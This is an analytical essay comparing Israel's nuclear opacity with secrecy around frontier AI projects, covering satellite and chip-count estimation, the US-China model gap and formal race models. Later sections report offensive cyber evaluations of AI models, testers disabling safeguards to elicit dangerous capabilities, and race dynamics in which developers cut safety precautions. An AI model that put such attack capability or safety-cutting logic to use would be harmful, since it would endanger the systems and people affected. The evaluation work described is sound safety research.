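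President Kennedy pressed Israel to accept regular American visits to Dimona, and teams went eight or nine times between 1961 and 1969. The visits made American estimates more confident but less accurate. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes how staff spent weeks before each visit disguising parts of the site. Israel completed the underground separation plant by 1965 and began producing plutonium in 1966. In March 1967, the State Department's intelligence bureau relayed a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that Dimona had a finished or nearly finished separation plant and that Israel could assemble weapons within six to eight weeks. The team that visited in late April reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

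American officials also wanted to share the visitors' findings with Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. According to a 1963 memorandum in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, reassuring Arab states would reduce the danger that Egypt would attack or make an all-out effort to get the bomb. Levi Eshkol, who had succeeded Ben-Gurion, preferred to leave Nasser uncertain. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) quotes a warning to President Johnson from his adviser Robert Komer: "To appear to be going nuclear without really doing so is to invite trouble."

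Eshkol gave way in June 1964, though historians have found no record that Johnson ever sent Nasser the message. In November 1966, Foreign Minister Abba Eban told the Americans that Egypt seemed "fairly relaxed" about Israel's nuclear intentions, according to a telegram published by Jewish Virtual Library. He said Eshkol no longer thought that keeping Nasser uncertain was worth the risk of an Egyptian build-up. Anyone who reassured Nasser in those years was unknowingly giving him false information.

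### The 1969 understanding

Israel publicly pledged that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Ben-Gurion made the pledge in 1962, and in 1965 Eshkol signed a memorandum with the United States that included it. Cohen writes in *Crossing the Threshold* that the pledge then meant, at a minimum, not testing, producing or possessing the weapons.

In November 1968 the United States and Israel were negotiating the sale of American Phantom jets. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, told the Pentagon's Paul Warnke he thought a country "introduced" nuclear weapons only by testing one or officially acknowledging it. Warnke thought having all the parts was enough. The two governments completed the sale, and each kept its own definition.

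The following year, most senior American officials wanted to press Israel harder, as *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) shows from declassified records. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, warned that failing to do so would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel". President Nixon refused to use the Phantoms as leverage. *Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions* (Israel365 News) reports that withholding the jets was also difficult in practice, because Washington would have to explain why, and the explanation would make Israel's bomb public.

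Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made the case for silence in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (July 1969). He reasoned that the United States might be unable to control the program but could persuade Israel to keep it quiet. That would be enough, he thought, because the international effects were "not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". He listed two objections to telling Israel that this was the American aim, and both turned out to be good predictions. The United States would be accepting complicity in a bomb it officially opposed, and Israel could let the world learn of it "indirectly but unmistakably" without breaking any promise.

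Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met alone on September 26, 1969, and no record of their conversation has surfaced. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that they struck a bargain. Meir apparently promised not to test nuclear weapons, declare them or otherwise make them visible, and the White House stopped pressing her. In October Rabin formally assured Washington that Israel would not become a nuclear power. In February 1970 he told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep nuclear weapons. The visits to Dimona ended. Five years later, the State Department refused to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced.

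### How silence might slow a race

A test or a declaration would have put Arab leaders under pressure to respond, because a president looks weak if his citizens know about the Israeli bomb and he does nothing. If he has heard about it only from his intelligence service, he can quietly decide that his money is better spent on tanks or schools. INSS's *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity, Arms Control Policy, and Iran* similarly argues that ambiguity is better for regional stability than a declared arsenal that others couldn't ignore.

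Silence also suited the superpowers. Washington could sell Israel jets without having to defend an Israeli bomb while it asked other countries to give up theirs. Moscow faced less pressure to protect its Arab allies. Kissinger feared that public knowledge of the bomb might lead the Soviet Union to offer the Arabs a nuclear guarantee, according to a passage quoted in Ynet's *Newly released documents show US attempts to halt Israeli nuclear weapons program*.

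Cohen thinks opacity served Israel well for a time. But the Arms Control Association's *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, a review of his 2010 book, reports that he now finds it "anachronistic and awkward", mainly because everyone knows the secret and Israelis can't hold the program to account. Shai Feldman, an Israeli strategist, had already argued in 1982 that Israel should declare its weapons. He thought an open deterrent would be more credible and would let Israel give up territory it held for protection. His plan required Arab leaders to adjust to a declared bomb without doing anything drastic, and if they would have done so, opacity prevented very little.

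### Egypt before and after 1967

Egypt reacted to Dimona even though Israel had not tested or declared a weapon. In early 1966 Nasser publicly threatened a preventive war if Israel developed nuclear weapons. Israeli intelligence officers didn't think the threat was practical, but they took the danger of an air raid on Dimona seriously. Rabin, then chief of staff, told colleagues that the site was "an ideal object for a limited attack" and that the whole world might support Egypt.

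In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai Peninsula. Reconnaissance planes flew high over Dimona on May 17 and 26, and the Israeli air force couldn't intercept them. According to Cohen, Egypt may have come within hours of bombing the site before Nasser called off the raid.

Historians usually attribute the crisis, which neither side wanted, to a series of blunders. The Wilson Center gives the standard example of false Soviet reports that Israel was about to attack Syria. Cohen's evidence, which comes mostly from Israel, shows fairly well that Israeli leaders feared for Dimona and therefore saw the Egyptian troops as more threatening. It reveals much less about why Nasser sent them. But uncertainty about Israel's program clearly failed to keep the two countries calm, and the crisis pushed the program forward. Technicians assembled the first devices without any known order from the government,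 because they couldn't imagine doing nothing at such a moment. Cohen suggests that Israel would have signed the NPT if the war had not broken out and the treaty had been ready a year earlier.

Egypt's later conduct fits the case for opacity better. It signed the NPT in 1968, ratified it in 1981, and never built a bomb. It attacked Israel again in 1973, but with conventional forces and to recover land it had lost.

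The years from 1967 to 1974 are the most informative. Egypt had broken off diplomatic relations with the United States, so Washington had little influence in Cairo, and Israel had not yet bombed a reactor. Neither American pressure nor fear of an Israeli raid convincingly explains Egypt's restraint. But Egypt had just lost a war, was short of money and relied on Soviet weapons, and Moscow didn't want its allies to have the bomb. Israel's silence may have made restraint easier for Nasser without being the main reason for it.

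The Israeli program was also further along after the war. Baliga and Sjöström observe that a country partway through a weapons program may invite a preemptive attack, while one that has finished it may be too dangerous to attack. Bombing Dimona before the war might have stopped Israel from getting the bomb, but bombing it afterward would have provoked a country that already had one.

### The programs that came anyway

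The political scientist Zeev Maoz argues in *The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy* (2003) that Israel's nuclear ambiguity sped up the region's conventional arms race and set off an unconventional one. He also doubts that the policy deterred an all-out Arab attack, and instead credits Israel's conventional strength and its diplomacy since 1973.

Iraq, Libya and Iran all worked secretly on nuclear weapons or the means to make them, and Syria built a suspected reactor with North Korean help. Several Arab states also acquired chemical weapons. Syria's most clearly served as a counterweight to Israel, whose conventional and nuclear forces Syria could not hope to match. Egypt has refused to join the ban on chemical weapons while Israel stays outside the NPT.

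Most of these governments had other reasons too. Egypt used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, when Israel was still finishing Dimona. Iraq used it against Iran in their war of 1980–88, during which Iran revived its nuclear program. The Jewish Press (2004), in a column hostile to Maoz's article, blamed Arab calls for Israel's destruction and Iran's disregard for its treaty obligations. The political scientist Yair Evron took the more moderate view that Israel's nuclear weapons had not influenced Arab military policy, except in Iraq.

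Even if Maoz is right about the motives, his evidence counts mainly against Israel having the weapons, rather than against keeping them secret. Iraq and Syria already believed that Israel had a bomb, and an announcement would have left them at least as sure. To show that silence made things worse, a critic would have to compare an undeclared arsenal with a declared one, but Israel has never declared its arsenal.

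### Silence, pressure and air raids

The absence of an Arab bomb is poor evidence that opacity works, because Israel also used force to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. NTI's *Israel Nuclear Overview* cites Israel's air strikes on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American aid gave Egypt another reason for restraint after it made peace with Israel in 1979.

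A leak in 1986 offers a better test. Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave the London *Sunday Times* details and photographs of the underground plant. The public now knew far more, but the Israeli government still said nothing. If public knowledge of Israel's weapons pushes Arab states to pursue their own, as Kissinger thought, Arab nuclear programs should have started or accelerated soon afterward. Egypt's didn't start, and Iraq's was already under way. Either an official declaration matters much more than public knowledge, or neither matters much.

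Records of what Arab leaders said in private would be better evidence. They might show that Egyptian ministers decided against building a bomb because Israel had not declared one, which would support the case for opacity, or because they feared losing American money or being bombed by Israel, which would support the other explanations. Without such records, the effect of Israel's arsenal on Arab conduct is, as the British research group BASIC says, "a matter of conjecture". There is much stronger evidence that silence spared Washington a confrontation with Israel, because American officials recorded that this was their aim.

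### Iraq before 2003

Saddam Hussein also kept others unsure whether he had banned weapons, although he had none to hide. Iraq destroyed its chemical stockpile and abandoned its nuclear program in 1991, then obstructed inspectors for years and left gaps in its records. Saddam hoped the doubt would deter his enemies, especially Iran.

The United States was also watching Israel. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country in this position, with one enemy that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would strike first if the country seemed to be growing strong. Evidence that reassures the second enemy can therefore encourage the first to attack.

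In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. The United States invaded the following March, and search teams found no stockpiles.

By then Saddam had tried to end the doubt by letting inspectors return in November 2002 and declaring in December that Iraq had no banned weapons. American officials didn't believe the declaration, partly because Iraq had lied before and partly because inspectors had missed its huge nuclear program until 1991. A few months of obstruction can create doubt that even years of honesty wouldn't remove. Some American officials wanted to overthrow Saddam whatever weapons he had, so perfect inspections might not have prevented the war, but the overestimate of his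 weapons made it much easier to justify.

### When doubt calms and when it provokes

Baliga and Sjöström's model of a big power facing a possibly armed small one helps explain the difference. Visible weapons may deter an attack, and they reduce the harm if one comes anyway. Hidden weapons can only reduce the harm, because the attacker decides without knowing about them. A country that can't hide whether it is armed therefore has more to gain from arming.

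Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage to the small country if it is unarmed and 20 if it is armed. A weapons program has a 50% chance of success. If inspectors reveal everything, the big power attacks an unarmed country 40% of the time and an armed one 10% of the time. The small country's expected loss is 40 without weapons and 2 with them, so starting the program reduces its expected loss by half the difference, or 19.

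Now suppose nobody can tell whether the country is armed, and the chance of attack is 30% either way. The expected loss is 30 without weapons and 6 with them, so the program is worth only 12.

| Cost of the program | With full inspections | With doubt | Effect of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | Arms | Arms | The big power sometimes attacks a country whose weapons would have deterred it |
| 12 to 19 | Arms | Doesn't arm | Fewer weapons |
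| Above 19 | Doesn't arm | Doesn't arm | No reduction in weapons, since there would have been none |

Doubt has a calming effect only in the middle row, where it protects an unarmed country well enough that weapons aren't worth acquiring. This effect also depends on the small country believing that the big power probably won't attack, whatever it finds.

Doubt is most likely to provoke a leader who would leave an unarmed country alone but attack an armed one that might be reckless. Baliga and Sjöström call this type a "tough dove". If American leaders in 2003 meant what they said about Iraq's weapons, they were tough doves, and Saddam's policy was wrong for dealing with them, though it may still have been right for dealing with Iran.

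The model fits Israel less well. It explains why a country might substitute doubt for weapons, and Eshkol may have hoped to do that in the mid-1960s, when he had not yet decided how far to go. But after Israel built the bomb, opacity could slow a race only by affecting what its neighbors built, and the model doesn't include neighbors who decide whether to match the small country.

### What an AI project would share with Israel

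The Israeli case is a reasonable guide to AI in two respects. Publicity would probably matter, as it did for Soviet leaders after Hiroshima. An unfinished AI project could also be alarming enough for rivals to attack before it can protect its owner, as Dimona was before 1967.

An AI project would also lack other conditions that made Israel's opacity workable. Israel's neighbors could assume that it had a bomb and plan accordingly for decades, because even an old bomb can destroy a city. An AI developer's rivals need to know whether its unreleased model is three months ahead or two years ahead, and a refusal to comment leaves them guessing. Even if everyone knew that the project existed, its progress would be secret in the ordinary sense.

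Rabin could also define "introduce" in terms of a nuclear test, which other countries would probably detect. AI has no equally clear event. A developer that promised not to be the first to introduce AGI would have to define what that meant, and it could use a very capable model internally without meeting its own definition.

Most Arab states lacked the means to match Israel, but the leading AI developers are only months apart and already spending heavily. They would probably keep building whether or not outsiders could see what they had, as the small country in the model does when weapons are cheap.

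Israel also had a protector, the United States, that wanted the matter kept quiet. Neither the United States nor China has such a protector, though a company in either country might. An American lab could tell its own government about a dangerous model and rely on officials to say nothing. In the Israeli case, American officials ended up keeping the information from Congress.

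## Estimating a closed AI project from outside

To judge whether an unreleased model is three months or two years ahead, an analyst can photograph the developer's data centers, estimate how many chips it has, and test the models it has already released. The analyst still has to guess how well the developer uses its chips and what it is keeping back.

### From photographs to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the size of data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof. This equipment, together with a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguishes a data center from a warehouse.

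The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. From this they estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

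Epoch AI then uses the site's power capacity to estimate how many chips it can hold. Suppose the site's computers can draw 100 megawatts and each chip uses 1 kilowatt. Servers and networking equipment raise the total to about 1.74 kilowatts per chip, so the site can hold around 57,000 chips. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner has been buying.

One group that estimates data centers' power from outside expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside, but each can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

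Analysts can apply the same method in China, where they have fewer permits to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of a campus in Inner Mongolia. The researchers took water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and colored smears left in the images by spinning fans as signs that buildings were operating. By August 2026 they estimated that the site could draw 170 MW and had as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

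Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The Corona satellites' early coverage was similarly partial, but analysts knew what a Soviet launch site looked like, whereas a small data center can look like many other kinds of building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers that draw more than 0.1 MW, and notes that hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can draw as much power.

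Infrared cameras may help an analyst find chips in a concealed building, because chips give off heat. The analyst could also look for unexplained electricity use, though this requires the power company's cooperation or, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests, stolen grid data. Neither method reveals who is using the chips. American AI developers rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and often keep the arrangements for particular sites secret.

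### Chip sales and people

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips instead of buildings. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled, obtained from domestic factories or used remotely through cloud services. It estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Remote use is one of the larger parts of this total, and a satellite survey of China would miss any that relies on chips abroad. Customs records don't include the smuggled chips. Even an exact national total wouldn't show how many chips a particular project had.

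Analysts can also watch the people who do AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that at most tens of thousands of people could help advance the best AI systems, so an intelligence agency could plausibly track unusual hiring or notice when specialists stop publishing. Watching researchers will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Agencies can also look for network traffic typical of a large training run, or intercept researchers' communications.

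Someone inside the project could reveal much more, but may be mistaken or may want outsiders to believe something false. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, discusses its computing resources and Huawei's chips. It compares his statements with technical papers and supply-chain data, much as the CIA looked for other evidence before accepting Penkovsky's word about Soviet missiles.

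### Why new methods are hard to see

Developers improve AI partly by finding better algorithms, which let them train a stronger model with the same chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The Horinger campus has about 10,000 times as much, so nobody looking at it from above could tell whether a small team inside had made an important discovery.

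Some methods leave larger traces. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in bigger ones, and some of the most valuable ideas help much more at large scale. To be sure of an idea, a developer must therefore run a large test, which needs many chips but looks like any other training run from outside.

An unreleased model is difficult to assess because outsiders can't test it. They can estimate how much computing power went into it, but they have to assume how efficiently the developer used that power.

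### How four reasonable guesses make an extreme one

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it a better guide to capability than raw computation. To estimate it for a secret model, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves (utilisation), the training time and the algorithmic efficiency.

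| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Training time | 30 days | 90 days | 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, compared with published methods | 1 | 5 | 5 |

An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations per second. Multiplying all the low values gives $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ effective operations, and multiplying all the high values gives $1.0 \times 10^{28}$, which is 81 times as many.

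Now suppose each row is a 90% range, so that there is a 5% chance that the true value is above the high figure and a 5% chance that it is below the low one. Suppose too that the inputs are independent and that each is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The combined 90% range, $R$, then comes from

$$\ln R = \sqrt{(\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 1.8)^2 + (\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 5)^2} \approx 2.31$$

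so $R$ is about 10. The range runs from about $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ to $3.7 \times 10^{27}$ operations. It is much narrower than 81-fold because all four inputs are unlikely to be near their high values at once.

The product of the four high values is nearly three times the top of this range, and the chance that the true value exceeds it is less than one in a thousand. Even a planner who thinks preparing too little is nine times as bad as preparing too much should prepare only for the 90th percentile, about $2.8 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which is just over a quarter of that product.

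An estimate of a closed AI project can become a worst case without anyone exaggerating. Suppose four specialists each report a high but believable figure, for the number of chips, utilisation, training time and algorithms. Each figure has a 5% chance of being too low, which sounds like ordinary caution. The person who multiplies them may also call the result cautious, without noticing that it has become a worst case. If all four specialists reported low figures instead, the result would be equally unlikely and would encourage complacency.

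The inputs may not be independent, however. A government that gives a project more chips might also let it train for longer and send it the best researchers. If each pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5 (in their logarithms), the combined range would be about 33-fold. If they were all perfectly correlated, it would be the full 81-fold. An analyst therefore has to consider why the inputs might move together before treating the 81-fold range as unlikely.

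The calculation also helps an agency decide what to investigate. Learning the exact number of chips would narrow the independent range only from tenfold to about eightfold. Learning the algorithmic efficiency would narrow it to about fivefold, but that is the input satellites can't see. Even a tenfold range could include important differences. Developers' safety frameworks in 2025 called for new tests after much smaller increases in effective compute: twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind.

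Analysts can still use extreme assumptions well if they test them one at a time. Epoch AI asked whether smuggling could let Huawei catch up with Nvidia in chip production. It assumed that in 2028 Huawei would smuggle in ten times as much of the specialized memory its chips need as it could get at home. Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's, so the extreme assumption is useful because it shows that Huawei would remain far behind even with that much smuggling.

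### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Few people had heard of the company before it caused American technology stocks to lose $1 trillion in value (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Many investors believed that DeepSeek had nearly matched the best American models for less than $6 million, and wondered why American companies were spending billions on chips.

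The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. It covered about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek wrote in the report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis soon estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about 24 times as many as it used for that training run.

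The two numbers are consistent, because one is for a single run and the other is for a whole company. Outsiders had underestimated DeepSeek before January, but within days many of them greatly overestimated its efficiency by comparing the cost of the run with American companies' entire budgets. They were right to be surprised by the model itself, though. R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026).

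The US government could have helped correct the estimate. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because leaders at the Commerce Department couldn't decide what to do. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found that they trailed the best American models in performance, cost and security.

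DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, caused much less alarm. Markets barely reacted, and nobody declared a new "Sputnik moment", Thorbecke writes in *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI*. But in July another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shook markets again, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

### Testing the released models

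CAISI compares models by treating them like students taking an exam. Each model $i$ has an ability, $\theta_i$, and each task $j$ has a difficulty, $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability as the Chinese model.

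By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The two estimates differed largely because they were based on different tests. V4 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

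CAISI has an interest in the result, since its job includes advancing American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before seeing the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. Developers can't easily prepare a model for an unpublished test, so CAISI's results are probably a better guide than DeepSeek's.

Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). A week after K3's release, the British and American governments published a joint test of its cyber skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 failed to run its own code on a target in any of 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser, while the strongest models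 succeeded in about 20. The test covered only cyber skills, where K3 was well behind, so it can't settle Moonshot's broader claim.

These results support the view that Western observers sometimes overrate Chinese AI, mainly by relying on scores that developers chose to publish. They can similarly overrate Chinese hardware. Chinese chips are catching up in specifications, but Epoch AI describes the software needed to use them as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

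### How far behind China is

| Comparison | Published | How far Chinese models trail American ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% in March |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, cyber skills | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Around 3% |

The GLM-5.2 figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which matched the June model overall with an American model from December 2025 and in cyber skills with another from February 2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

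Stanford's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed" may be consistent with a lag of several months, because a small percentage gap can represent a long time if many models score near the top of a test. DeepSeek V4 was three points behind GPT-5.5 on those mathematics problems and 34 points behind on PortBench.

Measuring the gap in months is also difficult, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores between two American models, one released five months earlier and the other eight. Comparing it with the stronger American model gives a gap of five months, and comparing it with the weaker one gives eight. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines, as CAISI does.

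Together, the tests suggest that in mid-2026 the best publicly available Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. Analysts disagree about whether the gap is growing. Thorbecke thought V4 showed that it was, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said the lag could be as long as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on training models with American models' answers. But Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and closed models shrinking this year, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

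None of these comparisons fully covers unreleased models. If American companies are holding back more than Chinese companies, the gap between the best systems in each country is larger than the gap between their products. It could also be smaller if a Chinese company has published one model and kept a much better one.

### The view from China

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the 3% gap the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper and has reasons to stress Chinese progress, just as CAISI has reasons to stress the American lead. A Chinese analyst would also find the figure harder to check than an American analyst would.

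Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, so CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. A Chinese analyst can't do this with the leading American models, whose weights are secret. CAISI also tested American models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off, so that the models wouldn't refuse dangerous tasks. An outsider using the public versions would get refusals and might underestimate what the models can do.

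Chinese analysts may also have no access to models that American companies offer only to selected users. In CAISI's tests of browser attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, while the best generally available American model scored 41%. Someone who could test only the public models would have underestimated the American lead until Anthropic or CAISI published results for Mythos. The Chinese claim of a 3% gap could therefore be accurate for public models but far too low once the models American laboratories hold back are included.

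### Why missiles were easier to estimate

American analysts in 1961 could count launchers, and each one meant a weapon that could destroy a city. Today's analysts can count chips fairly well, but a chip isn't a weapon in itself. They can't usefully count models, because a developer can copy a model as easily as any other file.

Estimates of AI also go out of date much sooner. Soviet launch complexes took so long to build that a photograph from 1961 could support a forecast more than a year ahead. Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved by about 14 points a year on its capability index since September 2024. At that rate, an accurate estimate is about 8 points too low after seven months, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By the time an intelligence agency has gathered its evidence, settled its disagreements and briefed the president, the rival may have a better model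 than the one in the briefing.

Test scores are also a poor measure of military value. In one part of the joint test, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the network had no defenders, and the testers had deliberately left a route through it and did not penalize K3 for actions that would have set off alarms. The result showed that K3 could attack a small, badly protected business, but it was little evidence about whether K3 could break into a military network.

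These tests are even further from measuring the capabilities that governments fear most. Rendall and colleagues describe worries that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defenses good enough to neutralize its nuclear weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if superintelligence were behind them. Governments that agree on every published test score could therefore still disagree about which of them would win a war.

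## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

In two formal models of technology races, letting competitors see one another's capability sometimes makes a disaster less likely and sometimes more likely. The argument for openness assumes that AI developers would relax if they knew from spies, satellites and published tests exactly how capable their rivals were. But a developer that learned its rival was only a week behind might cut its safety tests short.

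### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $x$, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$, and then chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $x - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

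A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. Enmity, $e$, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The size of $\mu$ determines how much capability matters compared with caution. If $\mu$ is 3, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, but teams' capabilities can differ by as much as three. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by giving up half its precautions.

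Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this under three assumptions about what the teams know.

With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability, so all teams choose the same safety level $s$ and each wins $1/n$ of the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also takes on an extra risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the expected loss are equal at $s = \mu/(en)$. If that figure is above 1, teams choose total safety.

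With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level of $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, again capped at 1. Strong teams are careful, while weak teams take large risks because they seldom win and so seldom suffer from the danger they create.

With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and only the top two teams matter. If the leader has an advantage of $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, and losing is worth $(1-e)s$. Overtaking becomes worthwhile once $s$ is above $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if its advantage is larger than $e$.

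Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the probability of disaster. In the table, $K$ stands for $en - e + 1$.

| What teams know | When $\mu$ is small | When $\mu$ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1-\frac{\mu}{en}$, if $\mu<en$ | $0$ |
| Their own capability | $1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)K}$, if $\mu<K$ | $\frac{K^n}{(n+1)\mu^n}$ |
| Everyone's capability | $1-\frac{\mu}{(n+1)e}$, if $\mu<e$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{(n+1)e}+\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{(n+1)e\mu^n}$ |

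### What openness does to two teams

With two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | $\mu$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Going from private to public information doubles the risk in the top row and lowers it by 11 points in the bottom one. These averages combine two opposite reactions. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and an enmity of 1 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster if it wins. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.4, its lead is only 0.1, so it cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.3, its lead is large enough for it to choose total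 safety, which removes the risk.

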